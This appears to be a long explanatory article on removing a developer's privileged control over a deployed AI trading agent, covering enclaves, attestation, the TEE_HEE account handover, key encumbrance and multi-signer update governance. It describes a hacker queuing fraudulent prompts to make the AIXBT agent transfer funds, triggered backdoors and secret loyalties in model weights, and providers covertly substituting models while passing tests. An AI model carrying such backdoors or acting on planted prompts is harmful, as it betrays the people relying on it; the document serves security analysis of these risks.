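# Removing a developer's control over a deployed AI agent and verifying that none remains

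## What control a developer keeps over a deployed agent

An AI agent is a program in which an AI model chooses actions, such as sending an email or placing an order, and carries them out through tools and accounts. Its developer is the person or organisation that built the agent, trained its model, or both. The developer normally keeps some control over the agent after deploying it for other people. The developer still knows the passwords, can send out new versions of the code, often pays for the machine it runs on, and may have planted behaviour in the model that nobody else knows about.

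For most software, the developer's continuing control is a convenience, since users want someone to fix the bugs. It is a problem when people rely on an agent to act independently of its developer, for example as an arbitrator or as the manager of money that belongs to many people. *VET Your Agent* (Grigor, Birnbach and colleagues, 2025) points to developers who impersonated their own agents for financial gain. One possible solution is a coordinator, a party independent of the developer that takes over, divides or ends the developer's powers over the agent. The coordinator could be a foundation, or a committee whose members must all approve a change. It remains unclear whether a coordinator can actually remove those powers, and how anyone else could check.

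In a hypothetical shared fund, forty people pool their money, and a small company builds an agent that reads market prices, decides on trades, executes them on a blockchain exchange and explains each one on social media. The members want the company to give up control of the agent. The technology for such an agent already exists. Grigor and colleagues built VeriTrade, a trading agent that takes prices and prediction-market data from public services, uses a Claude model to choose trades and executes them on a decentralised exchange.

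### The parts of an agent

Grigor and colleagues define an agent as a pair, (Core, T). Core is a language model that takes a transcript and returns text and a set of tool calls, and T is the set of tools it may use. At each step, the surrounding code runs the tool calls, appends the results to the transcript and calls the model again. This definition is enough for proving theorems about agents, but it leaves out most of the people who can interfere with one. Splitting the agent into six parts helps identify them.

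The model's weights are the numbers, set by training, that determine how the model responds. The scaffold is the code that calls the model. It assembles the text the model receives, including a set of standing instructions called the system prompt, and acts on the model's output. Memory is a store of notes and documents, and the scaffold inserts passages from it into later transcripts. The agent acts through tools and accounts. For the fund, these are a wallet, an exchange, some price services, an email address and a social-media profile, most of them with a password or key. The inference provider is the company that runs the model on its own hardware and returns answers over the internet. The host is whoever operates the machine that runs the agent's code.

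Nous Research, an AI company, helped build TEE_HEE, a bot whose makers locked themselves out of its social-media account. The company listed four parts of an agent that a developer can control: the memory, the loop of code, the accounts and the model. The provider and the host also belong on the list, because both can reach the agent without the developer's help.

A single company seldom holds all six. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng et al., 2026) documents thirty widely used agents as of the end of 2025. Almost all depended on the GPT, Claude or Gemini model families, and only the frontier AI companies and Chinese developers ran their own models. OpenAI controls both the model and the scaffold of its ChatGPT Agent, but HubSpot's Breeze, which businesses use to build agents, runs on OpenAI's models, and the customer configures what each agent does. In cases like Breeze, "the developer"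 is two or three organisations, and a coordinator has to deal with each of them. Outsiders would also struggle to see what they were taking over, since 23 of the 30 products were fully closed source.

### Five powers

Privileged access is any ability that ordinary users lack to read, instruct, alter, stop or impersonate an agent. A control channel is any route, open or hidden, by which someone can use that access.

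Read access can expose the agent's notes, its prompts and the trade it is about to make. The memory database's administrator and the host have read access, and so does the inference provider, because every prompt goes through its servers. For a fund, read access alone is worth money. *Autonomous Agents on Blockchains* (Algithami, 2026) explains that traders on public blockchains already watch pending transactions and profit by trading ahead of them. Someone who can see the agent's plans would see each trade even earlier.

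Instructing an agent means giving it orders that it treats as authoritative, through the system prompt, an operator's dashboard or a note inserted into its memory. In March 2025, AIXBT, a bot that comments on cryptocurrency markets, lost about 55 ETH, then worth some $100,000. According to the maintainer's account in The Block's *AI crypto bot AIXBT lost $100,000 worth of ETH* (2025), a hacker had gained access to the bot's dashboard. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1003*, which presents the events as alleged, adds that the hacker queued two fraudulent prompts and the agent then made the transfer. If so, the hacker did not need the wallet's key, and neither would a developer with a similar dashboard.

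A developer can alter the agent itself by updating its code or retraining its weights. The inference provider can also alter it, by secretly running a different model from the one it advertises. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) tested how well customers could detect such a substitution. They trained classifiers to tell a model's text from that of a compressed version of the same model and got accuracies between 48.7% and 51.7%, no better than guessing. The same set-up had earlier told different models apart with about 98% accuracy. A provider can also recognise likely test questions and send only those to the genuine model. The study focused on providers who cut costs, but a provider could use the same substitution to run a model that favours particular investments. In October 2026, *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity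 Substitution* still described audits based on output alone as offering limited robustness.

The power to stop an agent is the most widely held. The host can switch off the machine, the provider can refuse service, and the developer can leave a bill unpaid. Users have this power less reliably. Staufer and colleagues found a documented way to pause or stop 20 of the 30 agents they studied, but found none for four others that ran autonomously. Stopping can also be partial, because a host can suppress or delay some of an agent's outputs and let the rest through. A machine operator who delayed the fund's sell orders by ten minutes whenever prices fell would be steering the fund without needing a password. Grigor and colleagues therefore claim only to authenticate the outputs that do arrive, and leave full independence from the host to future work.

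Impersonating means acting under the agent's name without going through the agent, and it takes only credentials. In early 2026 the security company Wiz found that Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, had left its main database open. The records included an access key for every registered agent, and according to Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook*, each key was enough to take over an account completely. Fortune (2026) reported around 1.5 million exposed credentials. An intruder could post as any of those agents without touching its model, code or host. The exposure is worse when a key controls money. Algithami calls a blockchain key a bearer asset: whoever has it controls the funds, and nobody can reverse a payment once it is final.

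Removing one of these powers does little to the others. Suppose the company moves the fund's wallet key into sealed hardware, so that it can no longer sign payments itself. It can still type an order into the dashboard, and the agent will sign. If the company deletes the dashboard, it can write a "conclusion" into the memory database that the agent will later treat as its own. If it gives up the database, it can release a new version of the code that restores the dashboard or sends out the key. The right to update the code is the most important power because its holder can recreate all the others. Removing the others achieves very little until that right is gone or someone else can veto its use.

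A coordinator might instead leave the powers in place but limit them. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) recommends wallets with spending caps, lists of approved recipients, time limits and emergency revocation rather than a bare key. A cap enforced by the wallet applies to the agent, anyone instructing it and anyone impersonating it. However, whoever holds the power of emergency revocation still has some control over the agent.

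### Enclaves, attestation and backdoors

The main tool for shutting out a machine's operator is the enclave, or trusted execution environment, a hardware-isolated area of a processor that the operator should be unable to read or alter. According to *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (2026), the hardware checks the code before launch, shields its memory from the operating system while it runs, protects its input and output channels, and encrypts what it stores. Some developers already use enclaves to shut themselves out. *Agent Inheritance Protocol* (2026) describes agents that generate and seal their own keys inside enclaves, so that even the person who deployed an agent can't extract its key or sign in its place. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (2026) treats agents that sustain themselves without human involvement as a near-term possibility.

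Remote attestation lets an outsider check an enclave. *RFC 9334* (Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues), a reference document from the body that develops internet standards, divides the work among an attester, a verifier and a relying party. The attester produces evidence about its own state, the verifier appraises that evidence, and the relying party decides what to do with the result. For the fund, the company would publish the agent's source code with a reproducible build, a way of compiling it that gives everyone the identical program. Any member could then compute the program's measurement, which is its cryptographic fingerprint. The enclave would create a wallet key internally, and the hardware would sign a statement containing the running program's measurement and the new wallet's address. The member would compare the two measurements and check the signature against the chip manufacturer's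 public key. If the measurements match and the signature is valid, the published program, unmodified, controls that wallet.

A backdoor is behaviour deliberately planted in a model or program that only someone with secret knowledge can reliably set off. The input or situation that sets it off is called the trigger. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, notes that the trigger has to be rare in normal operation, or the odd behaviour would make users suspicious. The fund's model might trade sensibly for a year and then, on seeing a particular phrase in a news item, buy a worthless token that the company owns. The company could cause this without any account, key or machine, as long as it could get the phrase into the news. A secret loyalty, which is an undisclosed and deliberately instilled tendency to advance some actor's interests, might not need a trigger.

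### The fund's channels

| Channel | Powers | Who holds it | How to revoke it | Evidence that it is gone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wallet key | Impersonate | The company, which created it | Create a new key inside an enclave and move all the money to its address | Attestation naming the new address; a public ledger showing the old one empty |
| Right to update the code | All five | Whoever controls the company's code and deployment accounts | Give the coordinator a veto over releases, or freeze the code | Reviewed source, a reproducible build and an attestation with the matching measurement, renewed after each restart |
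| Dashboard and system prompt | Instruct | The company's staff | Delete the dashboard; fix the prompt inside the measured program | A review of the source that finds no other entrance for orders |
| Memory database | Read, instruct, alter | The company's administrator | Encrypt it under a key that exists only in the enclave; restart from contents the members have inspected | Attestation of the program holding the key; the inspected contents |
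| Email and social-media accounts | Read, impersonate | The company; the platforms' own staff | Let the enclave set new passwords, remove recovery options and end old sessions | Attestation of the program that made the changes; nothing comparable for the platforms |
| Inference provider | Read, instruct, alter, stop | The provider; the company as its customer | Transfer the customer account, or run an open model inside an enclave | Contracts and statistical tests for a remote model; attestation of the weights for a local one |
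| Host | All five without an enclave; mainly stop and delay with one | The cloud firm; the company as its customer | Move to enclaves on machines that the coordinator rents, ideally from several firms | Attestation, for reading and altering; a working second host, for stopping |
| Backdoor in the weights | Instruct, possibly more | Whoever trained or fine-tuned the model | Replace or retrain the model | Tests and training records, which lower the probability without settling the matter |

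The wallet row shows why replacing a secret works better than handing it over. The company could promise that it kept no copy of the old key, but, as Nous Research argues about passwords, people cannot forget on purpose and nobody can verify a promise to forget. Emptying the old address avoids this problem because any copies of its key then control no funds.

Several of the other revocations only move a channel to someone else. The coordinator ends up with a veto over updates, a customer account at the provider and a contract with the host. An audit that checked only for the company's access would come back clean even though the coordinator held most of the channels the company used to have.

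### Known channels and unknown ones

The table lists the known channels. Revocation closes all of them, and it is clear when that work is finished. Ruling out a hidden channel is a different kind of task, because it requires showing that the table is complete, and nobody has a list of every existing channel to check it against.

The only way to argue that no hidden channel remains is from how the system is built. The claim holds if the hardware lets data in and out of the enclave only through the routes the program opens, the program opens only the routes its source declares, and the model has no planted response to data that arrives through them. Evidence can support each of these assumptions, but the attestation does not prove them.

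Birkholz and colleagues state that a verifier has to trust the manufacturer or its hardware, and that physical possession of a device makes a number of attacks possible. A signed statement from a machine in the company's own office therefore gives the fund's members less assurance than the same statement from a machine the company cannot touch. The device's state might also change immediately after it produces the evidence, so members have to decide how old a statement they will accept. Even an enclave that nobody can alter may leak through a side channel, which NIST defines as a way to infer a secret from such things as running time or power consumption.

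Users can know which program is running without knowing what it does. Attestation ties a computation to a specific piece of code but cannot by itself show that the code has any trustworthy property, according to *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026). *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (2026) describes a design in which an open-source wrapper containing a safety filter runs in the enclave, and the developer's private agent runs inside the wrapper as a secret input. Users can verify that the filter handled every response, but they learn nothing about the agent. If the fund adopted this design with a filter that blocked payments above $10,000, the members could confirm the limit but not whether the agent obeyed the company on payments of $9,000. Publishing the agent's source code would help only as far as reviewers understood it. For developers who refuse to publish,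 *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* suggests having a language model inside an enclave inspect the private code and issue a report tied to the code's fingerprint, though the members would then have to trust the model's judgement.

The assumption about the model is the hardest to support. A fingerprint of the weights shows that nobody has changed them since it was taken. If the company planted a backdoor before then, the members have verified weights that contain it, and every later attestation will confirm only that those weights are unchanged.

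Outside services add assumptions of their own. Grigor and colleagues prove that when each component of an agent has a sound proof system, the combined proof is sound as well, but only against the adversaries in

Adv(agent) = Adv(Core) ∩ Adv(tool 1) ∩ … ∩ Adv(tool n),

where each Adv on the right is the class of adversaries that one component's proof can withstand. The intersection keeps only the adversaries that every component can withstand, so one price service with a weak proof lowers the guarantee for the whole agent. The theorem also rests on the assumption that each outside service behaves as its interface specifies, and collusion between the host and such a service is out of scope. If the company had a friend at the price service, the fund would fall outside the guarantee even after the coordinator had closed every channel in the table.

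## Handing over an agent's accounts and keys

If the coordinator takes over the fund's social-media account and changes the password, the company is locked out, but the members must now trust the coordinator to forget the new password. That promise is as hard to verify as the same promise from a developer. The usual solution is to have a program inside an enclave generate the password and never reveal it, so that the members can check the program instead of relying on someone's word.

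### How TEE_HEE took over its accounts

In 2024, members of Nous Research and of Teleport, a project of the blockchain research organisation Flashbots, tried such a handover with TEE_HEE, a bot that posted on X every thirty minutes and had its own Ethereum wallet. Phala, whose Dstack software ran the bot, says in *truth of AI Agent* that it went live on 29 October. Earlier bots such as Truth Terminal relied on a person to copy the model's output to X, so followers could not tell whether the model or the person had written a post. TEE_HEE ran on Intel TDX, which puts a whole virtual machine, including its operating system, inside an enclave.

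The wallet was the easy part. The program generated the private key inside the enclave and never passed it to any outside service. The accounts were harder, because X and the email provider offer ways to get back into an account without its password. Nous Research describes the handover in these steps:

1. The developers gave an email address and its password to the program, which was operating a web browser inside the enclave. The program checked that the email account had no recovery options, then generated and set a new password.
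2. The program logged in to X, generated and set a new password there too, and linked the X account to the email address it had just secured.
3. It deleted any phone number, disconnected all apps and ended all existing sessions.
4. It logged in to X again to obtain an OAuth token, a credential that lets software read and post without the password.

The team dealt with the email account first because anyone who can read the email can reset the X password. They chose the provider Cock.li because it allows accounts without a recovery address. They also had to remove connected apps because each might have its own token. *TEE-enabled Social Games* describes an earlier experiment in which Teleport used such tokens. Volunteers gave an enclave program permission to use their X accounts, and the program used it to post one tweet. The program set the one-tweet limit, and the volunteers could withdraw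 permission on X's settings page.

On X, the program removed apps and sessions after changing the password, so the developers could not log back in and add new ones. The email steps are less reassuring, because the program checked for recovery options before it changed the password, and the published steps do not include ending old email sessions. A sceptic would have to find out whether a session the developers had opened earlier could remain active.

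### Reading the attestation

Immediately after the X password reset, the program obtained an attestation from the hardware. Nous Research lists four important fields, and Phala adds a set of registers that record how the machine started.

| Field | What it contains | What a sceptic does with it |
|---|---|---|
| MRTD | The fingerprint of the virtual machine's image and start-up settings | Launch the published image with the same settings and compare fingerprints |
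| Runtime registers, RTMR0 to RTMR3 | Fingerprints of what the machine loaded as it started | Recalculate them from the published files and log |
| User report data | A value that the program supplies, here the name of the X account | Read the source code to see when the program can supply it |
| Hardware configuration | Whether the machine's firmware is up to date with a version known to be secure | Reject a machine with outdated firmware |
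| Signature chain | Certificates that link the statement to Intel | Check each signature up to Intel's root certificate |

In SGX, an older Intel enclave technology, a special enclave on the machine creates an attestation key and signs statements with it (*Blindfold*, 2022). A second, machine-specific key certifies the attestation key, and Intel's root key certifies the second key. Anyone who extracted an attestation key from the hardware could forge an entire statement.

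RTMR3 connects the statement to the bot's program. It is a log that the machine can add to but not edit. Each time the machine records an entry, it replaces the register's value as follows:

new value = SHA-384(old value ‖ entry),

where SHA-384 is a standard fingerprinting function and ‖ means joining two strings of data. The final value depends on every entry and on their order. TEE_HEE's log had three entries: the fingerprint of the file system, the fingerprint of a certificate and an application identifier. Phala ran the three through the formula and got exactly the value in the signed statement.

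The application identifier is the fingerprint of a configuration file, which identifies the bot's packaged program by its own fingerprint. A sceptic can therefore trace Intel's signature to a particular package, then download and inspect it. Checking that the package matched the published source code was harder. Phala acknowledged that the operating-system image was not yet fully reproducible, and presented fully reproducible application packages as a future goal. Until the packages were reproducible, a sceptic had to inspect the compiled program.

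The team also could not publish the configuration file, because it contained passwords for outside services. Instead, Phala provided a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement about some data is true without revealing the data. The proof showed that the secret file had the right fingerprint and that a particular line named the right package. The rest of the file, including any other settings, stayed hidden, and whoever wrote the file knew the passwords in it.

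In the decoded statement, RTMR1 and RTMR2 are all zeros, the starting value of a register in which the machine has recorded nothing, even though RTMR0 to RTMR2 are supposed to cover the core of the operating system and its first files. Phala doesn't explain this. A sceptic would need to establish that another field covers the missing parts.

The user report data ties the signed statement to a particular account. The hardware signs whatever value the program supplies, without checking it. The account's name is evidence of a takeover only because, according to Nous Research, the program cannot produce a statement with that name until it has taken exclusive control of the account. Checking this requires reading the code, because if a developer could enter any name, the signature would still be valid but would show nothing about the account. The fund's members would likewise have to confirm that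 the program generated the wallet key itself rather than importing it.

An attestation covers only the program. About ninety minutes after TEE_HEE's launch, someone created a cryptocurrency token, $TEE. Phala wrote that the attestation made it easy to verify that the bot had no link to the token. That may be true of the bot's code, but the attestation could not show whether the bot's makers had bought or created the token with their own wallets. Nous Research did state that the project had no affiliation with any token.

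### What the handover left out

TEE_HEE's model ran outside the enclave. The program in the enclave sent prompts to OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to AI models, and Nous Research says it relied on OpenRouter to run them faithfully. Like any inference provider, OpenRouter could have read the prompts and changed the answers. The attestation would have been the same, because the program would still have posted whatever text came back.

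The developers could also switch the bot off, since it ran on a single machine and would stop if that machine were unplugged. The virtual machine had no administrator login or remote-access server, so Nous Research thought an administrator could influence the bot only by stopping the virtual machine.

The third gap was deliberate. Seven days after launch, the program was to print the account credentials to a log that the human administrator could read. The administrator could then recover the account or move it to a new agent. This is in tension with the project's README, indexed by Ecosyste.ms (2024), which lists a technically irreversible transfer of control among the core requirements for autonomy. The same README lists the seven-day recovery period as a security feature.

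The release also limits what the attestation can show. A sceptic who checked it on 30 October 2024 could conclude, given all the other assumptions, that only the program had the X password. The same file would still pass those checks on 30 November, when the administrator should have had the password for more than three weeks. The release date appears only in the source code, so a member of the fund would have to check the code for any instruction that discloses a secret later.

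There was a good reason for the release. If an enclave has the only copy of a password and the machine fails, the account is lost, and a fund loses its money too. In *X Account encumbrance with Twitter Agent Service*, a later design from the cloud-computing project Marlin, a program in an enclave computes its passwords from data supplied by a separate key-management service. The service returns the same data after every restart as long as certain settings stay the same, so the program can recover its passwords without storing them or showing them to a person. The members would then have to trust the key-management service as well, because anyone who could make it release that data elsewhere could compute the passwords.

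Marlin also closed some routes to the accounts that TEE_HEE's published steps do not cover. Its program replaces the email account's recovery phrase and regenerates the keys that X issues to software developers. Outsiders can query the program at any time to find out whether it still has sole control, and it checks, among other things, that the X account has only one registered app. They also need an attestation of that program, since any server could return a reply claiming sole control. An AI agent operates the browser during the handover, and the setup includes a key for OpenAI's service. If an OpenAI model directs the browser, an outside company is involved in a handover meant to exclude outsiders.

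Under both designs, a platform such as X can still suspend an account or let somebody else into it. Nous Research mentions that the agent could limit the damage by signing each post with its wallet key, with readers ignoring unsigned posts. X's staff could still delete a post, but they could not forge one that readers who check signatures would accept.

### Why exclusive ownership is harder to prove than possession

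A simple test can show that the coordinator is able to get a signature from a key. The members send the coordinator a random number to sign, then check the signature against the public address. The test can't show whether the company still has a copy of the key, because the signature would be the same either way.

The coordinator also may never have had free use of the key. *Liquefaction* (2024) challenges the common assumption that each blockchain key has a single owner. It describes key encumbrance, in which an enclave holds the key and a program controls who may use it and for what. In its example, the owner of a voting key rents it to a briber for one vote, and the enclave prevents the owner from voting at the same time and overriding the briber. The briber doesn't have to trust the owner, and neither of them has to see the key.

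The company could use the same method on the fund by keeping the wallet key in an enclave that signs whatever the coordinator asks for and, during a market crash, whatever the company asks for too. Until the crash, the coordinator would pass every test of possession. TEE_HEE used encumbrance for the opposite purpose, to keep its makers out. Because either side can use the technique, the members need to see the rules as well as the signature, and to know that the key has never existed outside the program that enforces them.

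Many agents fail the second condition from the start. *Key Management for Autonomous AI Agents with Crypto Wallets*, a proposal on an Ethereum research forum, begins with a user who gives an agent an existing private key. Putting that key into an enclave protects it from the server's operator, but the user has already seen it. This wasn't a flaw in the proposal, which was about protecting the user's money, but it would be one for a fund whose members want to exclude the previous owner.

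The same proposal considers doing without an enclave. The user could split the key among several machines that each run a copy of the agent and sign together only when they agree on a transaction. Nous Research holds that only enclaves can provide exclusive ownership, and rules out such joint computation. *Liquefaction* notes that joint computation could also encumber a key in principle, but less practically. Joint computation could suit the fund if the machines created the key shares together, so that the complete key never existed anywhere. The members would then have to trust the machines' operators not to collude.

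A reply on the forum proposes going further and eliminating the key, so that there is nothing for anyone to copy. A program on the blockchain would hold the money and release it only on receiving a mathematical proof that the published agent had chosen the transaction. According to the reply, generating such proofs for the most advanced models is highly challenging, so for now the idea suits simple agents or small parts of complicated ones. Anyone able to alter the blockchain program would also still control the money.

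Enclaves do not fully solve the forgetting problem, because the hardware has a private key of its own. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* lists, among the assumptions behind enclaves, that their creator did not keep a copy of that key. The members of the fund would have to trust that a chip manufacturer kept no copy, instead of trusting that a small company had forgotten a password. This is probably safer, since the manufacturer has less interest in the fund and much more to lose.

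Cryptographers have worked on a related proof that someone has unrestricted knowledge of a key. An ordinary proof of knowledge guarantees only that the prover as a whole could produce the secret, so an enclave that limits the key's use can pass, as can a group whose members each hold one share. D'Antona, Hoffmann and Pietrzak (2026), in *SPoCK*, explain how two earlier designs rule out such provers. Both designs require the prover to run a fingerprinting function on a huge number of inputs, and assume that an enclave or a group could keep only a fraction of these inputs hidden. The prover must know the rest openly, and those are enough to reconstruct the key.

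The earlier designs require so much computation that their inventors suggested using outdated Bitcoin-mining machines. D'Antona and colleagues make the prover do the calculations one after another. This particularly hampers a group that holds shares of the key, because its members have to exchange messages repeatedly. The proof therefore needs far fewer calculations and might run on standard hardware. A variant that also requires a lot of memory protects better against enclaves.

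If the fund's coordinator produced such a proof, the members would know that the coordinator was not merely renting the key under the company's rules. The company could still have a copy, because two parties who both know a key can both produce the proof. The company's failure to produce one would show nothing, because it could be refusing to try. The proof is also wrong for an agent that is supposed to have sole control, since nobody should know that agent's key. No test of this kind can show that a secret is absent from everywhere else. The only good argument for exclusivity is that an attested program created the key and never let it out.

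### Copies that stay behind

The company can move the agent's money to a new wallet, but it can't undo its earlier access to most of the agent. It trained or chose the model, wrote the prompts and had access to the memory until the handover, and it may have copies of all three. Copying leaves no mark on the original, so inspecting the transferred agent can't reveal whether the company made copies.

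Recent designs for transferring agents do little to stop the seller from keeping a copy. Under ERC-7857, an Ethereum standard for trading AI agents, a blockchain token represents the agent, and its model, memory and character description are stored elsewhere in encrypted form. To sell the agent, the seller's system proves that it has the original data, that it has re-encrypted the data under a new key, and that it has encrypted that key so that only the buyer can decrypt it. The buyer signs to confirm that the new files are available. This process protects the buyer from receiving the wrong files, but the seller can still keep the originals, and a seller who created the agent will have had them in readable form.

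The standard allows two kinds of proof. An enclave that does the re-encryption can handle both parties' keys without showing the new one to the seller. A seller who uses a zero-knowledge proof knows the new key, and the standard warns that the seller will be able to see the buyer's next update unless the buyer encrypts the data again. In the fund's case, the company could then keep reading the agent's notes after the sale.

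The standard's sample code has further gaps. One function changes the token's registered owner without re-encrypting the files, so a buyer could become the registered owner while the files stayed under the old key. Another function deliberately clones an agent into a second token. An administrator can also replace the component that checks the proofs, which is itself a control channel. HackQuest's *TEE Agent*, a hackathon prototype, decrypts an agent's private files only inside an enclave, runs the agent there and re-encrypts the files on transfer. This would protect notes the agent wrote inside the enclave, but not files the developer wrote beforehand.

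*Agent Inheritance Protocol* imagines a standard from 2035 under which every agent on a blockchain must have a human owner and a designated heir. When a registry confirms the owner's death, the heir can claim the agent. In this scenario, attackers forge death certificates to take agents from living owners, and eventually an agent creates a fake human to inherit it. The standard and the attacks all concern who counts as the owner. Even if the registry recorded an inheritance correctly, a rival who had copied the agent's memory years earlier would still have the copy.

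*Runtime-Independent Persistent Agents* (Zhao and Zhao, 2026) gives the clearest treatment of copies. It defines a persistent agent by its identity record, memory and code, and allows everything else to change, including the model and the machine. When an agent moves, the old machine stops taking work and saves the agent's state. The system also raises a counter, and cooperating software rejects any later action that carries the old number. The new machine checks the saved state, loads it and resumes the same tasks. When Zhao and Zhao tested their own system, Enoch, the agent completed five supervised round trips between two sets of AI software. When they deliberately interrupted a task, the agent recovered, and the system rejected an outdated reply.

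Enoch's counter works only with software that checks it, and services such as Slack and Telegram don't. Zhao and Zhao point out that two copies of an agent's directory contain the same identifier, so the identifier can't show which is the real one. They also say their guarantees don't cover a malicious copy with working credentials. To stop such a copy, the outside service must reject it, someone must revoke its credentials, or an independent authority must decide which copy may act.

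New credentials would stop the company's copy from trading or posting as the fund, but the company could still use the copy to predict the fund's trades. It could feed the copy the same market prices, see what it would buy, and buy first. This would give the company some of the advantage of read access without any connection to the fund's machine. Because language models usually choose their words with some randomness, some predictions would be wrong, but the company could still make money if the copy were right often enough. Even without a backdoor, the company could also privately test thousands of invented news items on the copy to learn which ones make it sell.

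How much this matters depends on the agent. TEE_HEE's makers published its code and considered it acceptable for the bot's thinking to be public as long as nobody could tamper with it. But predicting a fund's next trade can be worth far more than predicting a joke on X. Using a public model doesn't solve the problem, because the company would still know which prompts and notes the fund uses.

The fund can make the company's knowledge go out of date. The agent could restart with an empty memory and encrypt its new notes with a key that exists only in the enclave. The coordinator could write new prompts or switch to another model, and the agent could randomly vary the timing and size of its trades. Each change makes the old copy less useful for predicting what the agent will do, but also makes the agent less like the one whose record persuaded forty people to invest.

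## Putting code changes under an independent coordinator

The company could use the right to update the code to recreate every power it has given up, so the fund's handover is not finished until the coordinator controls that right too. The coordinator has to keep the agent's secrets away from unapproved code, because members who only check attestations might detect a harmful update too late. If the company released a version that printed the wallet key to a log, the members would see a new measurement, but the money might already be gone.

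### How dstack ties secrets to approved code

Dstack, the software that ran TEE_HEE, lets the company start any program it likes but gives the agent's keys only to approved ones. An unapproved program would start without the wallet and without any way to decrypt the agent's memory. Zhou, Wang and Yin (2025), in *Dstack*, describe the chain from source code to keys. For the fund, it would work like this:

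1. The company publishes the source code of the new version.
2. Someone builds the program from that source in a way that lets others confirm where it came from.
3. The company submits the program's fingerprint to a smart contract, a program on a blockchain that anyone can inspect. Once enough signers agree, the contract adds the fingerprint to its list of approved versions.
4. A machine starts the program in an enclave, and the hardware signs an attestation.
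5. A key-management service checks the attestation and reads the contract. It releases the agent's keys only if the fingerprint is on the list.

The contract also lists approved machines, according to Phala's *Understanding Onchain KMS*, unless its owner has chosen to allow any machine.

The fingerprint covers a settings file, so changing any field in it produces a new fingerprint. But the file contains only the names of the environment variables, settings that an operator supplies when the program starts, and not their values. If the fund's agent read its system prompt from such a variable, whoever supplied the value could give the agent new orders without changing the approved fingerprint. The signers should insist that the settings file contain the prompt itself.

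The key-management service calculates each application's keys from a single root key and the application's identifier. An approved update keeps the same identifier, so the new version gets the old wallet and can read the old memory. The keys don't depend on a particular chip, so the agent can move if its machine fails. The drawback is that the wallet key no longer exists only in the agent's enclave. Anyone who learned the root key could calculate the wallet key without the signers' approval.

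Zhou and colleagues describe two ways to store the root key. In the simpler one, every computer in the service has a full copy, so the key survives as long as one computer does, but a break-in at any of them exposes it. The alternative is Shamir's secret sharing, which splits the key so that only a minimum number of computers can reconstruct it. For a minimum of three, the root key s is hidden in a random curve

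f(x) = s + a₁x + a₂x² (mod p),

where a₁ and a₂ are random numbers and p is a large prime. The first computer holds f(1), the second f(2), and so on. Any three points determine the curve and therefore s. Two points fit some curve for every possible s, so they reveal nothing.

Zhou and colleagues present both methods as already developed, but *Security model*, a document in the project's repository, calls the root key "currently a single point of trust" and describes shared generation as a future plan. The fund's members would need to find out which method their service uses.

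Phala also operates the shared contract that lists approved operating systems. zkSecurity's *Audit of dstack* explains that the operating system records the agent's fingerprint in one of the enclave's registers. A dishonest operating system could record an approved fingerprint and run different code. If the coordinator controls only the fund's own contract, whoever controls the operating-system list still has an indirect way to change the agent.

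### Who can approve an update

The contract initially belongs to whoever deployed the agent, in the fund's case the company. The company can transfer it to a group of signers, a contract that imposes a delay, or an organisation that decides by vote. Phala's *On-chain Governance Model* treats group approval and delays as optional. Without them, one administrator can make changes that take effect immediately. For serious use, Phala recommends five to seven signers from at least two organisations, approval by at least two-thirds of them, and a delay of 24 to 72 hours. A vote of all forty members would spread the power more widely, but few of them could judge a code change.

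Lit Protocol's *Upgrade Governance* describes a working service built on dstack. Two of four signers must approve each release, and there is no delay. Lit says that no single party can change the code, but also that it controls all four keys. The arrangement therefore protects customers from a rogue Lit employee but not from Lit itself. Customers who want more protection can run the software themselves and appoint their own signers.

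Other projects have not got that far. *RFC: dstack-webhost*, a draft for a hosting platform built on dstack, reported in April 2026 that the audit log worked but the link to a blockchain contract did not yet exist.

### Three signatures out of five

Suppose the fund's coordinator is a committee of five. Three members must sign each update, and an approved update then waits 48 hours. If t of n signers must approve an update, n − t + 1 can block it by refusing, so three members of this committee can block an update. Phala's two-thirds rule would require four signatures from a committee of five, and two refusals or two lost keys could then block every future update.

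If the company has no seats among the signers, it needs three outsiders to sign each update. But it still writes the code, so it can hide a harmful line in a useful one. Lit expects its signers to confirm that the program came from reviewed source, recalculate its fingerprint and review the changes since the last version. A signer who skips that review approves the fingerprint without knowing what changed.

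The company may also be able to bring back an old version. Lit leaves old versions on the approved list so that its staff can return to one without a vote. If version 1.0 had a flaw the company could exploit, and the company still ran the machine, it could restart version 1.0 months after the committee approved a fix. The committee should remove old versions from the list once it is confident in the new one.

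With one seat, the company needs two outsiders to sign an update. It can't normally block one alone. But if two of the other signers have lost their keys, the remaining two need the company's signature, and the company can ask for something in return.

With three seats, the company controls the agent again. It can approve a version that prints the wallet key, wait 48 hours and take the money. It can also replace the other two signers through the same approval process. Phala's *Governance Operations* tells signers who object to withhold their signatures and talk to the others, but describes no veto for a minority. The 48-hour wait therefore protects members only if they can withdraw their money during it. The company might not even need three official seats, because an apparently independent signer could secretly rent out a key through the kind of encumbrance described in *Liquefaction*.

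The committee can't fully undo a bad approval. Once a malicious version has had the keys, the company may have copied them, and removing that version from the list doesn't delete the copies. The fund would have to move its money to a new wallet before the company took it.

The same rules slow down honest repairs. Suppose that at 9 a.m. on Monday, a researcher reports that a malformed price message can make the agent send money to a stranger. The company has a fix by noon, and three signers have checked it by 6 p.m., but the repaired version cannot get its keys until 6 p.m. on Wednesday. The flawed agent remains exposed for 57 hours after the report, and for the last 48 of them anyone could find the flaw by comparing the published versions.

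Withdrawing approval from the flawed version would be no faster, because Phala applies the delay to removals too and allows no exception for emergencies. Removal also would not stop an agent already running, because the service checks the list only when a machine starts and requests keys. The agent would keep its keys until someone restarted it. The committee could adopt a shorter delay for urgent repairs, but the company could then call any update urgent.

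### Freezing the code, approving changes or only stopping the agent

The committee does not have to allow any updates. It could freeze the code, or have the power to stop the agent without being able to change it.

| Setting | What the company can still do | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| No updates | Exploit any flaw it already knows about | Nobody can repair the agent or adapt it when an exchange or model provider changes its service |
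| Updates with the coordinator's consent | Propose code and try to deceive or bribe three signers | Slow repairs, constant review work, and a committee that could itself take the money |
| Emergency stop without edit rights | Exploit known flaws until someone stops the agent | Nobody can repair the agent, and whoever controls the stop can use it at a harmful moment |

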